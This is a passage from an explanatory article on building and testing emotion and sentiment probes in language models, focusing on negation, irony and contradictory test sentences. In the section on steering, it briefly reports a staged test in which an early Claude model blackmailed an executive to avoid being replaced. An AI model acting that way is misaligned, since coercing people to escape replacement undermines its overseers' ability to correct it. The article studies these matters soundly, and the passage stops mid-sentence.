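# Testing emotion probes in language models with negation, sarcasm and opposing perspectives

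## How emotion and sentiment directions are built and read

An emotion probe takes numbers that a language model computes while processing a text and turns them into a score for an emotion such as joy, grief or anger. Researchers use these probes to study how models process feelings in stories and conversations, and some would like to use them to supervise models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built emotion probes for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they suggest running such probes on deployed models, so that a surge in the desperation score could trigger a human review.

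In the sentence "On what should have been her wedding day, Maya gave the champagne to the neighbours," the vocabulary is festive, but a competent reader takes Maya to be unhappy. A happiness probe would score the sentence high if it tracked word polarity, the positive or negative charge that words have regardless of context. It would score the sentence low if it tracked implied emotion, which is the emotion a competent reader attributes to a stated person, called the experiencer, given the whole passage. Here the experiencer is Maya, and anyone using the score to learn how she feels needs it to track implied emotion. Word polarity and implied emotion agree in most emotional writing, so a high score usually doesn't show which one the probe has picked up. Only a contradictory item, a passage in which the two have opposite signs, can show this.

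### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, with each layer adding an update to every token's vector. The resulting running total for each token is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares twelve small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In that model, a twenty-token sentence produces 640 activations, and a researcher who wants one emotion score has to decide which to read.

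Layers copy information between tokens through attention. In these models attention is causal, meaning that a token receives information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In Maya's sentence, "should have been" comes before "wedding", so the activation at "wedding" can reflect that no wedding took place. In "The wedding was cancelled", the cancellation comes after "wedding", so the activation at "wedding" cannot reflect it at any layer, and scoring that word as happy is not a mistake. In the lowest layers an activation is still close to the vector for the word itself, while higher layers have had more opportunity to mix in the context.

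### From two averages to a score

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Take a set $P$ of positive texts and a set $N$ of negative ones, fix a layer and a token position, and write $\mathbf{h}(x)$ for the activation of text $x$ there. The difference of means is

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\mathbf{h}(x).$$

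Whatever the two sets share on average cancels out. Whatever differs on average stays in, wanted or not. The probe score of a new text is the projection of its activation onto that direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|}.$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and positive texts averaged (3, 1) while negative texts averaged (1, 1). Then $\mathbf{d}$ is (2, 0), and a text at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 when projected onto $\mathbf{d}$. The text is less positive than this score suggests, because the midpoint between the two averages already scores 2. For zero to be meaningful, one has to subtract an average activation before projecting, as *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does. Subtracting the midpoint in this example gives the text a score of 0.5.

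A direction built by contrasting positive and negative texts is a sentiment direction, an axis with two ends. A centred score near zero on it fits both a neutral text and a text whose strong positive and negative content balance out. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) met a version of this ambiguity in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Besides the sentiment direction $\mathbf{y}$, they found a direction $\mathbf{x}$ for "this word is emotionally charged", and noted that a positive direction $\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{y}$ and a negative direction $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}$ describe the same plane equally well. The geometry does not settle whether the model has one axis with two ends or two separate directions. Either way, a probe that reads only $\mathbf{y}$ discards the difference between no feeling and mixed feeling.

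An emotion direction usually has one named end and a crowd at the other. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, write it out for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}_e$ for the mean activation of texts about emotion $e$, and $n$ emotions in all,

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \boldsymbol{\mu}_e - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq e}\boldsymbol{\mu}_k = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\boldsymbol{\mu}_e - \bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}\right),$$

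where $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ is the mean of all $n$ class means. (The right-hand form follows by rearranging. It means that subtracting the other emotions and subtracting the average of all of them give the same direction at slightly different lengths.) On the vector for sadness, a centred score near zero means that the text is about as sad as the average emotional text in the training set. The text may be neutral, or it may be furious. A negative score means "less sad than the rest", and what that amounts to depends on which emotions make up the rest.

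Khan and colleagues also note that the eight vectors sum to zero. Before the vectors are rescaled to equal length, the eight scores for any text therefore sum to zero too. If the joy score falls, the other seven must rise by the same amount in total, so a higher sadness score after a drop in joy is weak evidence that the model represents sadness in particular. Sun and colleagues avoid this constraint by subtracting the mean of neutral texts instead, so all the emotion scores can rise together and a score of zero simply means "like neutral text".

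Emotion and sentiment directions still overlap a good deal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among their emotion vectors accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. A vector for grief is thus partly a vector for negative sentiment, and a contradictory item can change its reading through that shared part alone.

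### Sentiment from film reviews

Tigges and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which were small even for 2023, and much later work builds on their method. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" using 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, choosing words for each prompt that were both positive or both negative. They recorded the activation at the adjective in each layer and kept the verbs for testing.

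To these activations they fitted a direction in five ways:

- Mean difference is the subtraction given earlier.
- K-means ignores the labels, sorts the activations into two clusters and joins the cluster centres.
- Principal component analysis, also without labels, takes the line along which the activations vary most.
- Logistic regression trains a classifier to tell positive from negative and uses its weights.
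- Distributed alignment search looks for the direction whose value, copied from one prompt into another, does most to change the model's verdict on the film.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), while a random direction's similarity to each was at most 0.02. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate one underlying direction. They also took the tokens with the most extreme scores in ordinary web text and had GPT-4 label them as positive, negative or neutral. The score's sign matched GPT-4's label for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method. But a first-layer activation still mostly represents the word itself, so this is close to a test of word polarity alone.

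### Emotions from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues started from whole passages instead of single adjectives.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each topic, which comes to 205,200 stories. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and asked the model to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.
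3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged over all stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.
5. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the principal components that explain half of the variance in those activations, and removed these components from every emotion vector.

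Step 5 has a compact form. If the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are the neutral components, the cleaned vector is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_e = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top})\,\mathbf{v}_e .$$

The term $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_e$ is the part of the emotion vector that lies along directions in which unemotional text also varies. Removing it made the scores fluctuate less from token to token, though Sofroniew and colleagues report the same qualitative findings without this step. In the Qwen models that Khan and colleagues studied, the same step helped to distinguish emotions but did not consistently help to predict sentiment. They warn that it may remove sentiment information along with the noise.

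Sofroniew and colleagues take most of their results from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. For user prompts, they often read the score at the last token before the model's reply, where it also predicts the tone of that reply.

Other groups choose differently at almost every step:

| Recipe | Texts | Token read | Mean subtracted | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | template film reviews | the adjective | negative reviews | each layer |
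| Sofroniew and colleagues | stories by the model | average from the 50th on | all 171 emotions | about two thirds up |
| Khan and colleagues | online comments with emotion labels | average of all | the other seven emotions | 14 or 18, by model |
| Jeong | short third-person passages | the last | 21 categories, one of them neutral | where the vectors lie furthest apart |
| Sun and colleagues | online comments with emotion labels | the last | neutral comments | each layer |

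These choices can matter more than the choice of model. When Jeong used the same recipe on five model families, the pattern of similarities among 21 emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 across families. Within each of two models, Jeong then compared variants of a recipe in which the model generates the stories. The variants differed in eight details, including the token, layer and centring, and the correlation dropped to between 0.02 and 0.03. A model therefore has no single sadness direction, and a test result depends on the recipe as much as on the model.

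### Patching, steering and summary tokens

A high probe score does not show that the model uses the direction. Activation patching tests whether it does. A researcher runs the model on "This movie was great", saves the activations, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" and overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones. If the verdict moves towards "great", the overwritten activations carried something that later layers use. A narrower version swaps only the component along one direction. When Tigges and colleagues did this in Pythia 1.4B, swapping along the mean-difference direction reversed the verdict on 82% of template reviews but only 17% of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. The direction from distributed alignment search, which they had fitted to produce this effect, reversed 100% and 54% respectively. A direction that works on templates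 can therefore account for little of the model's verdict on natural prose.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Khan and colleagues scale the added vector to between 1% and 5% of each activation's length. In a staged test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced 22% of the time. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "desperate" raised this rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but poorer evidence about what they measure. Sun and colleagues propose that steering along emotional axes affects refusals and flattery by making particular words, such as "sorry" or "sure", more or less probable. A direction that tracked only vocabulary could also steer a model this way.

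A summary token is a token with no emotional meaning of its own, such as a comma or a name, where a model stores sentiment from earlier words. After "John hates parties," the model stores some of the negative sentiment at the comma, and it uses both the comma and "hates" when processing later tokens. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger, 2024), the published version of the 2023 work, reports that erasing the sentiment direction at commas alone cut accuracy on film reviews from 100% to 82%. Summary tokens are promising places to read sentiment in a contradictory item, because a comma at the end of a clause comes after everything in the clause and has little polarity of its own.

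### Why the training texts confound words with emotions

In the film-review template, the adjective and the verb always agree in sentiment, so no prompt pairs a reviewer who enjoyed the film with bleak words. Labelled comments have a similar defect, which motivates the test passages without emotion keywords in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026). *AIPsy-Affect* notes that the field relies on a handful of collections, and that a probe that distinguishes "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence may have detected only the word "furious".

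The ban on emotion words in the stories of Sofroniew and colleagues still allows words that often appear near them. One story for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is close to arrest, and Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out that many of its words occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Two of the five sample stories for "nervous" have a character wiping sweaty palms on jeans. Even static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, can sort stories of this type by emotion well above chance.

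Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence that their vectors respond to more than vocabulary. When they changed only the dose in a prompt about taking Tylenol for back pain, the score for "afraid" rose as the dose became dangerous. Word polarity cannot explain the rise, because the words hardly changed. However, the test doesn't include cases where word polarity conflicts with the meaning of the prompt, and a direction can respond to both.

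A little algebra shows what happens if it does. Suppose that positive words add a vector $\mathbf{a}$ to an activation and a positive implied emotion adds $\mathbf{b}$, with the signs reversed for negative ones. In training texts the two always come together, so the difference of means is $2(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})$. An ordinary happy sentence then has a centred score of $\|\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}\|$, which can be large whether $\mathbf{a}$ or $\mathbf{b}$ does most of the work. Maya's sentence contributes $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$, and its score is

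$$\frac{(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})}{\|\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}\|} = \frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2-\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}\|}.$$

If opposing contributions to the score simply add, its sign depends only on which is larger at that layer and token, and a score near zero can come from two strong contributions that cancel. Real activations may not combine this simply.

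## What deleting the emotion words can and cannot show

The most direct way to find out whether a probe depends on emotion words is to test it on passages in which the situation implies an emotion but no word names it. For *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of how models encode and express emotion, GPT-4o-mini wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events under a ban on words like "happy" and "sad". Anthropic banned emotion words from its stories for the same reason. A probe that fails on such passages must have needed the emotion words, but one that succeeds may still be responding to other words associated with the emotion, such as "funeral" and "urn" for sadness.

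### Keeman's vignettes

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, ran the fullest test of this kind. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 third-person vignettes covering eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance) without using emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo beside a small urn. Each emotion appears in three topics, so that a probe can't pass by detecting the topic of bereavement instead of grief. Another 96 vignettes, the neutral controls, cover the same topics without the emotion. For comparison, Keeman used 80 crowdsourced texts that contain explicit emotion words.

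He ran all of these through base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt asked the model to classify the emotion and ended with "Answer:", and he recorded the activation at the final colon. He trained logistic-regression probes on these activations at every layer. The probes could therefore learn whatever distinguishes these particular texts, unlike a ready-made emotion direction applied to the vignettes.

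Keeman measured success by AUROC, also written AUC. For two classes, this is the probability that a probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On emotional against neutral vignettes, the probes reached 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models, and they levelled off between layers 3 and 6. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without keywords, by 1.1 to 6.6 points:

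| Model | Eight-way AUROC, keywords | Eight-way AUROC, no keywords | Trained on keywords, tested without | Trained without, tested on keywords | Activations cluster more by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 | stimulus set |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 | stimulus set |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 | emotion |
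| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 | stimulus set |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 | stimulus set |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 | emotion |

(Keeman compares the eight-way figures with a chance level of 12.5%, but that is the chance level for accuracy. For AUROC it is still 0.5.)

Keeman concludes that the models can detect that a text is emotional without keywords, and that identifying which emotion it is is a separate process that keywords help. He considers the hypothesis that emotion circuits merely spot keywords falsified, and he is right if "keywords" means words that name emotions.

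The transfer columns matter most for the probes described earlier, because people usually train those on texts full of emotion words. Such a probe kept an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, so most of what it had learned was not specific to the missing words. Probes trained on the vignettes and tested on the keyword texts did better in every model, by 1.5 to 11.5 points. Keeman takes this to mean that a probe trained without keywords picks up a purer emotion signal. But part of the gap arises because the keyword texts are easier for any probe to classify. To allow for this, one can compare the transferred probe's score on each set of texts with that of a probe trained on that set. The gap then shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.2 points in the 8B and 9B models, but remains at about 5 and 6 points in the two 1B models. Keeman's explanation may therefore hold for small models, but in larger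 ones there is little of the gap left to explain.

The last column comes from silhouette scores, which compare how close a text lies to its own group with how close it lies to the nearest other group. In four of the six models, the texts grouped more strongly by stimulus set than by emotion, though all the scores were low (at most 0.133 on a scale from −1 to 1). In those models, a grief vignette tended to be closer to the other vignettes than to the keyword texts about grief. Keeman attributes this to the keywords, but the two sets also differ in who wrote them and in style, and any of these differences could explain the separation. They could also explain the drop of 1.1 to 6.6 points, which was measured by switching from one set to the other rather than by removing keywords from otherwise identical texts.

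Keeman also disabled attention in layer 9 of the instruction-tuned 1B model, which cut its accuracy by 52.5% on keyword texts and by 91.7% on vignettes. This fits the idea that small models need more processing when no word names the emotion. No single layer was as important in the larger models.

His patching results are harder to interpret. He copied activations from keyword texts into the model's run on a vignette. When the two texts shared an emotion, the patch succeeded in six or seven of 8 pairs (75% to 87.5%) at the best layers, but with so few pairs, the confidence interval for seven successes runs from 53% to 98%. When the emotions differed, it succeeded in all 17 pairs. Keeman infers that a patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then classifies the vignette correctly by itself. However, he defines success as a shift towards the emotion of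 the source text. By that definition, a perfect score for rage patched into grief would mean that the patch did transfer rage. The result therefore supports his conclusion only if success is defined differently.

### How much vocabulary is left

Keeman checked his vignettes against lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus about 35 positive and 35 negative words. Most vignettes contained none of the emotion words and at most one of the positive or negative words. The lists are short and cover six emotions, while the vignettes cover eight. He also wrote every vignette himself and had no panel of readers to confirm which emotion each one implies, a limitation he acknowledges.

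He did rule out the possibility that the probe had learned to tell vivid prose from flat prose. He wrote 24 richly detailed texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and the probe for the instruction-tuned 1B model classified none as emotional. But a text about watchmaking also lacks the vocabulary of theft, illness and death, so this control can't show whether the probe detects an emotional situation or the words people use to describe one.

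His follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect*, gives a better idea of what remains without the emotion words. It pairs each of its 192 vignettes, including the original 96, with a neutral version that has the same characters and setting. In one pair, a father looks at his daughter's college fund. In the rage version, he has thrown the papers, the balance is zero and his brother has signed the withdrawals. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers, the balance has grown and the deposits are automatic. Neither version names an emotion, but "thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" have different associations from "sorted", "grown" and "deposits".

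Keeman scored these texts with VADER, a sentiment tool that combines fixed scores for individual words using a few rules. None of the 441 strongly charged words it recognised named an emotion, but they included "death", "died" and "wrong". His reported test statistic implies that VADER gave a randomly chosen emotional vignette a more negative score than a randomly chosen neutral one about 69% of the time. A transformer fine-tuned to classify emotions, which processes whole sentences, did only slightly better, at about 73% by the same calculation on its own emotionality score.

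VADER's scores did not separate the emotions, however. The median score was slightly positive for grief and clearly negative for amazement. A single score per word, from bad to good, therefore can't explain how the probes distinguished eight emotions. Static word vectors might, because they represent each word with hundreds of numbers.

### What averaged word vectors can do

Barenholtz tested this on stories like Anthropic's. He took three standard sets of static word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, and built emotion directions from those averages with the difference-of-means recipe. If a story has $n$ words with vectors $\mathbf{w}_1,\dots,\mathbf{w}_n$, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is an emotion direction of length 1, the story's score is

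$$s(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}_i\right)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}} .$$

Every word has a fixed score for each emotion, and a story's score is the average of its words' scores. Word order makes no difference, and no word changes another's contribution. Deleting "desperate" from a hundred-word story removes one term from the average and leaves the other ninety-nine unchanged.

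Anthropic has not released its stories, so Barenholtz used a replication in which a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote stories for twelve emotions from the same prompt. The replication discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, nearly all because they named an emotion, and kept 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Barenholtz built the directions on three quarters of the topics and tested them on the rest.

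On these unseen topics, the averaged vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Directions built without the stories, using only the vectors for the emotion labels (e.g. the vector for one label minus the average of the other eleven), still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. So even when the emotion word was banned, the remaining words were close enough to it in ordinary usage to reveal the emotion much of the time.

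A small model may write more stereotyped stories than Claude does, which would help the word vectors. But the result also held for human writing. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. Barenholtz then removed every comment containing any of 244 emotion words or related words, about a quarter of the data, and the AUC fell by only about one point. The emotion words had therefore added very little information that neighbouring words didn't also provide.

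*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives similar evidence for a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. It compares emotion vectors from layer 31 with vectors built from the same stories using the model's input embeddings, which are its own static word vectors. The patterns of similarity among emotions in the two sets of vectors correlated at 0.882, about as high as the average for the model's first twelve layers (0.887). The finding concerns averages over many stories, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of vector would score a single difficult passage.

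These results don't show that language models only average words. Barenholtz did not run a language model on the emotion stories, so his 0.84 to 0.88 can't be compared directly with a language model's score on them. Where he could compare, the models usually did better. For example, averaged word vectors separated sentences describing pain from matched controls at 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The averaged vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all the language models could do. He also notes that his baseline can't test causal findings, such as the effect of steering on blackmail, because an average of word vectors has no behaviour to change. He claims that successful decoding doesn't by itself show that a model represents more than the associations of words.

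Nobody appears to have published a test of averaged static vectors on Keeman's vignettes. It would be easy to run, because both the vignettes and the vectors are public. An AUC near 0.5 would greatly strengthen his case, while an AUC near 1 would mean that his main result needs no contextual processing. VADER's 69% suggests something in between, but VADER is crude and static vectors would probably do better.

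The closest evidence in Keeman's own data is the probe's behaviour at layer 0, where he describes it as effectively a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. At that layer, it gave the 24 vivid neutral texts an average probability of 0.32 of being emotional, and some scored above 0.5. By layer 10, the average had fallen to 0.04. The layer 0 scores differed between texts even though the colon has the same embedding in every prompt, so "layer 0" must already include some information from the text. The drop is decent evidence that later layers correct some of the false alarms that vocabulary causes, but it doesn't show how many of the correct detections vocabulary alone could have produced.

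### Rephrasing until a model fails

If associated words are the problem, one could delete those too. Sosea and Caragea (2025) came close to this in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*. They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify emotions in Reddit comments and posts from a cancer forum. Five students then rephrased texts that BERT had classified correctly, making the emotion less explicit while preserving the meaning. The students saw BERT's new confidence after each attempt and stopped when BERT misclassified the text or after four attempts.

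One comment began "Wife left me and I am just broken", and BERT gave sadness a confidence of 0.78. By the fourth version, the writer's wife did not want to be with him and he had picked up his old habits. BERT's confidence fell to 0.23 and it chose another emotion. The students produced 6,104 rephrasings, and the models' F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) fell at every step. For the Reddit comments:

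| Model | Original | 1 rephrasing | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| OPT-IML, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

On the cancer forum, BERT fell from 0.73 to 0.09 and ChatGPT from 0.73 to 0.16. Sosea and Caragea also translated the Reddit comments into German and back, which changes the wording but keeps many of the emotion words. ChatGPT still scored 0.59 on these, so rewording alone does not explain the drops.

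These falls look more dramatic than they are. BERT's score was bound to fall, because the students kept going until BERT failed. Each test set also includes every original text that BERT had got wrong (1,322 of the 3,067 Reddit comments), and some of those are probably ambiguous or mislabelled. A separate group of annotators checked whether 175 examples from each collection preserved the original meaning and emotion. Their agreement was good (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75), but some rewrites probably don't convey exactly the original emotion. The models are also old, and the scores measure their answers rather than their activations, though a model can represent an emotion internally and still answer wrongly.

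The types of rephrasing are more useful here. Sosea and Caragea call a text implicit if it contains no emotional cues, and misleading if its cues suggest the wrong emotion. One misleading example begins "amazing, I love" and goes on to complain that the rules changed just before a deadline. Both types became more common as the students needed more attempts. By the fourth attempt, misleading texts were nearly as common as texts with explicit cues, so students who set out to remove cues ended up adding false ones. Sosea and Caragea conclude that misleading cues are the most effective way to fool the model, but they infer this from how often each type occurs and don't report separate scores for each type, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

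### Why contradiction is the stronger test

The notation from the previous section makes the difference between omission and contradiction precise. There, positive words added a vector $\mathbf{a}$ to an activation and a positive implied emotion added $\mathbf{b}$. Take the worst case, a model in which implied emotion adds nothing, so that $\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{0}$ and the probe direction lies along $\mathbf{a}$. Deleting the emotion words from a happy passage leaves weaker associations behind, which add $\lambda\mathbf{a}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The centred scores are then

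$$\underbrace{\|\mathbf{a}\|}_{\text{emotion words present}}\qquad \underbrace{\lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|}_{\text{emotion words deleted}}\qquad \underbrace{-\|\mathbf{a}\|}_{\text{happy passage, negative words}}$$

and a neutral passage scores about zero. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the passages, and not on how far apart their scores are. If $\lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|$ is small but consistently larger than the noise, this probe scores 1.000 with the emotion words deleted despite having no access to implied emotion. To rule it out by deletion, a researcher would have to bring $\lambda$ down to zero, and it is hard to describe a bereavement without using any words that occur more often near "grief" than near "joy". In a contradictory item the leftover associations work against the probe, so the researcher doesn't need to remove them all. The probe gets the sign wrong.

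Barenholtz asks more generally for tests in which the words point to one answer and the property being tested points to another. Averaged static vectors can't pass such tests reliably. "It was not a triumph, it was a disaster" and "It was not a disaster, it was a triumph" contain the same words, so their averaged vectors are identical and every direction gives them the same score.

Deleting the emotion words is still useful for some purposes. Someone who wants to detect distress in messages that never name it may not care whether the probe responds to the situation or to the associated vocabulary, as long as it works on the messages they receive.

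Contradictory items need checking too, because an item's words may not contradict its meaning even when its author thinks they do. The pain sentences that Barenholtz reanalysed included descriptions of injuries that explicitly don't hurt. Averaged word vectors scored these well below the sentences describing pain, as the language models did, presumably because the words for numbness were enough to lower the score despite the injuries. A test author therefore has to check that the words suggest the wrong answer, and running static vectors on the finished items is an easy way to do it.

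## Building sentences whose words and implied emotion disagree

Words and implied emotion sometimes disagree in ordinary writing. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) examined 231 social-media posts that their writers had tagged with an emotion word and that still contained a strongly charged word after the tags were removed. In 26.8% of these posts, all the strongly charged words had the opposite polarity to the tagged emotion. A researcher could compare probe scores for posts like these with scores for ordinary posts, but the two groups would also differ in topic, length and style. Writing sentences in sets of four is safer, because word polarity and implied emotion can then vary independently while everything else stays nearly constant.

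### The crossed design

Each set combines positive or negative words with a positive or negative implied emotion. Two letters label each version, with word polarity first, so PN has positive words and an unhappy experiencer. PP and NN are ordinary sentences, while PN and NP are contradictory items. Here is one set for each of three phenomena:

| | Negation (Lena's emotion) | Irony (Priya's emotion) | Opposing perspectives (Ben's emotion) |
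|---|---|---|---|
| PP | After the call, Lena was really happy. | Priya's boss gave her an extra week of paid leave. "Lucky me," she said. | In a glorious final, Ben won against Anna. Ben went home. |
| PN | After the call, Lena was not happy. | Priya's boss gave her an extra week of night shifts. "Lucky me," she said. | In a glorious final, Anna won against Ben. Ben went home. |
| NP | After the call, Lena was not sad. | Priya's boss gave her an extra week of paid leave. "Poor me," she said. | In a dismal final, Anna lost against Ben. Ben went home. |
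| NN | After the call, Lena was really sad. | Priya's boss gave her an extra week of night shifts. "Poor me," she said. | In a dismal final, Ben lost against Anna. Ben went home. |

Because attention is causal, the researcher should read the score at a token that comes after all the relevant information and is the same in all four versions. The final full stop works for negation and irony. For opposing perspectives, the second "Ben" is a good choice because the model has processed the result by then and the token refers to the right person. The first "Ben" would not work because it comes before "won" or "lost" in two of the versions.

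Write $s(\text{PP})$ for the mean probe score of all the PP sentences at one layer and token, and likewise for the other versions. The word effect $L$ is the average rise in the score when the words change from negative to positive and the implied emotion stays the same. The implied effect $E$ is the average rise when the implied emotion changes and the word polarity stays the same:

$$L=\tfrac12\left[s(\text{PP})+s(\text{PN})-s(\text{NP})-s(\text{NN})\right]$$

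$$E=\tfrac12\left[s(\text{PP})+s(\text{NP})-s(\text{PN})-s(\text{NN})\right]$$

Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

$$E+L=s(\text{PP})-s(\text{NN}),\qquad E-L=s(\text{NP})-s(\text{PN}).$$

Ordinary sentences therefore show only the combined effect of the words and the implied emotion. Measuring the difference between the two effects requires sentences in which they conflict. If the probe scores "not sad" above "not happy", the implied emotion has the larger effect, and if it scores "not happy" higher, the words do.

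There is one condition. $L$ can be negative, for instance if a model overcorrects for negation, and a large negative $L$ could outweigh $E$ in size. Multiplying the two identities settles when this happens:

$$E^2-L^2=\left[s(\text{PP})-s(\text{NN})\right]\left[s(\text{NP})-s(\text{PN})\right].$$

If the probe scores PP above NN, the sign of $s(\text{NP})-s(\text{PN})$ shows which effect is larger in magnitude. A probe that fails this condition can't distinguish "really happy" from "really sad", so it isn't worth testing on anything harder.

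### A worked example and the overtaking layer

The scores in this example are invented:

| | $s$(PP) | $s$(PN) | $s$(NP) | $s$(NN) | $L$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −2.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Late layer | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

At the early layer, $L=\tfrac12(2.0+1.6+1.5+2.1)=3.6$ and $E=\tfrac12(2.0-1.5-1.6+2.1)=0.5$, so changing the words moves the score about seven times as much as changing the emotion. At the late layer, the scores of the contradictory items are in the opposite order, and $E$ is nearly three times $L$.

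Someone who tested only ordinary sentences would see a gap between PP and NN of 4.1 at the early layer and 3.4 at the late layer. They might well choose the early layer for their probe because it separates happy from sad sentences better, even though it responds almost entirely to the words.

The overtaking layer is the first layer from which $E$ exceeds $L$ and continues to do so. With $L_m$ and $E_m$ for the effects at layer $m$,

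$$\ell^{*}=\min\{\ell : E_m>L_m \text{ for every layer } m\ge\ell\}.$$

If $E-L$ first becomes positive at layer 11, falls below zero at layer 12 and stays positive from layer 13 onward, the overtaking layer is 13. Some models may have no overtaking layer, because $E$ never exceeds $L$ or exceeds it only in middle layers.

Raw effects are hard to compare across layers because activation vectors usually grow longer as updates accumulate, and a researcher fits a separate direction at each layer. Rescaling a layer's scores doesn't change the sign of $E-L$, so it doesn't move the overtaking layer. For a curve, researchers can plot the share $E/(E+L)$, which rises from 0.12 to 0.74 in the example, but this share is easy to interpret only if both effects are positive. Adding a constant to all four scores changes neither $L$ nor $E$, so the location of the score's zero point doesn't affect the comparison.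 It does affect any claim that negation turned a positive score negative, so researchers making that claim need neutral sentences to establish the zero point.

The two effects also have a simple meaning in terms of the earlier vectors $\mathbf{a}$ (for positive words) and $\mathbf{b}$ (for a positive implied emotion). With $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ for the probe direction, scaled to length 1, $L=2\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ and $E=2\,\mathbf{b}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. If the contributions simply add, one further combination must be zero:

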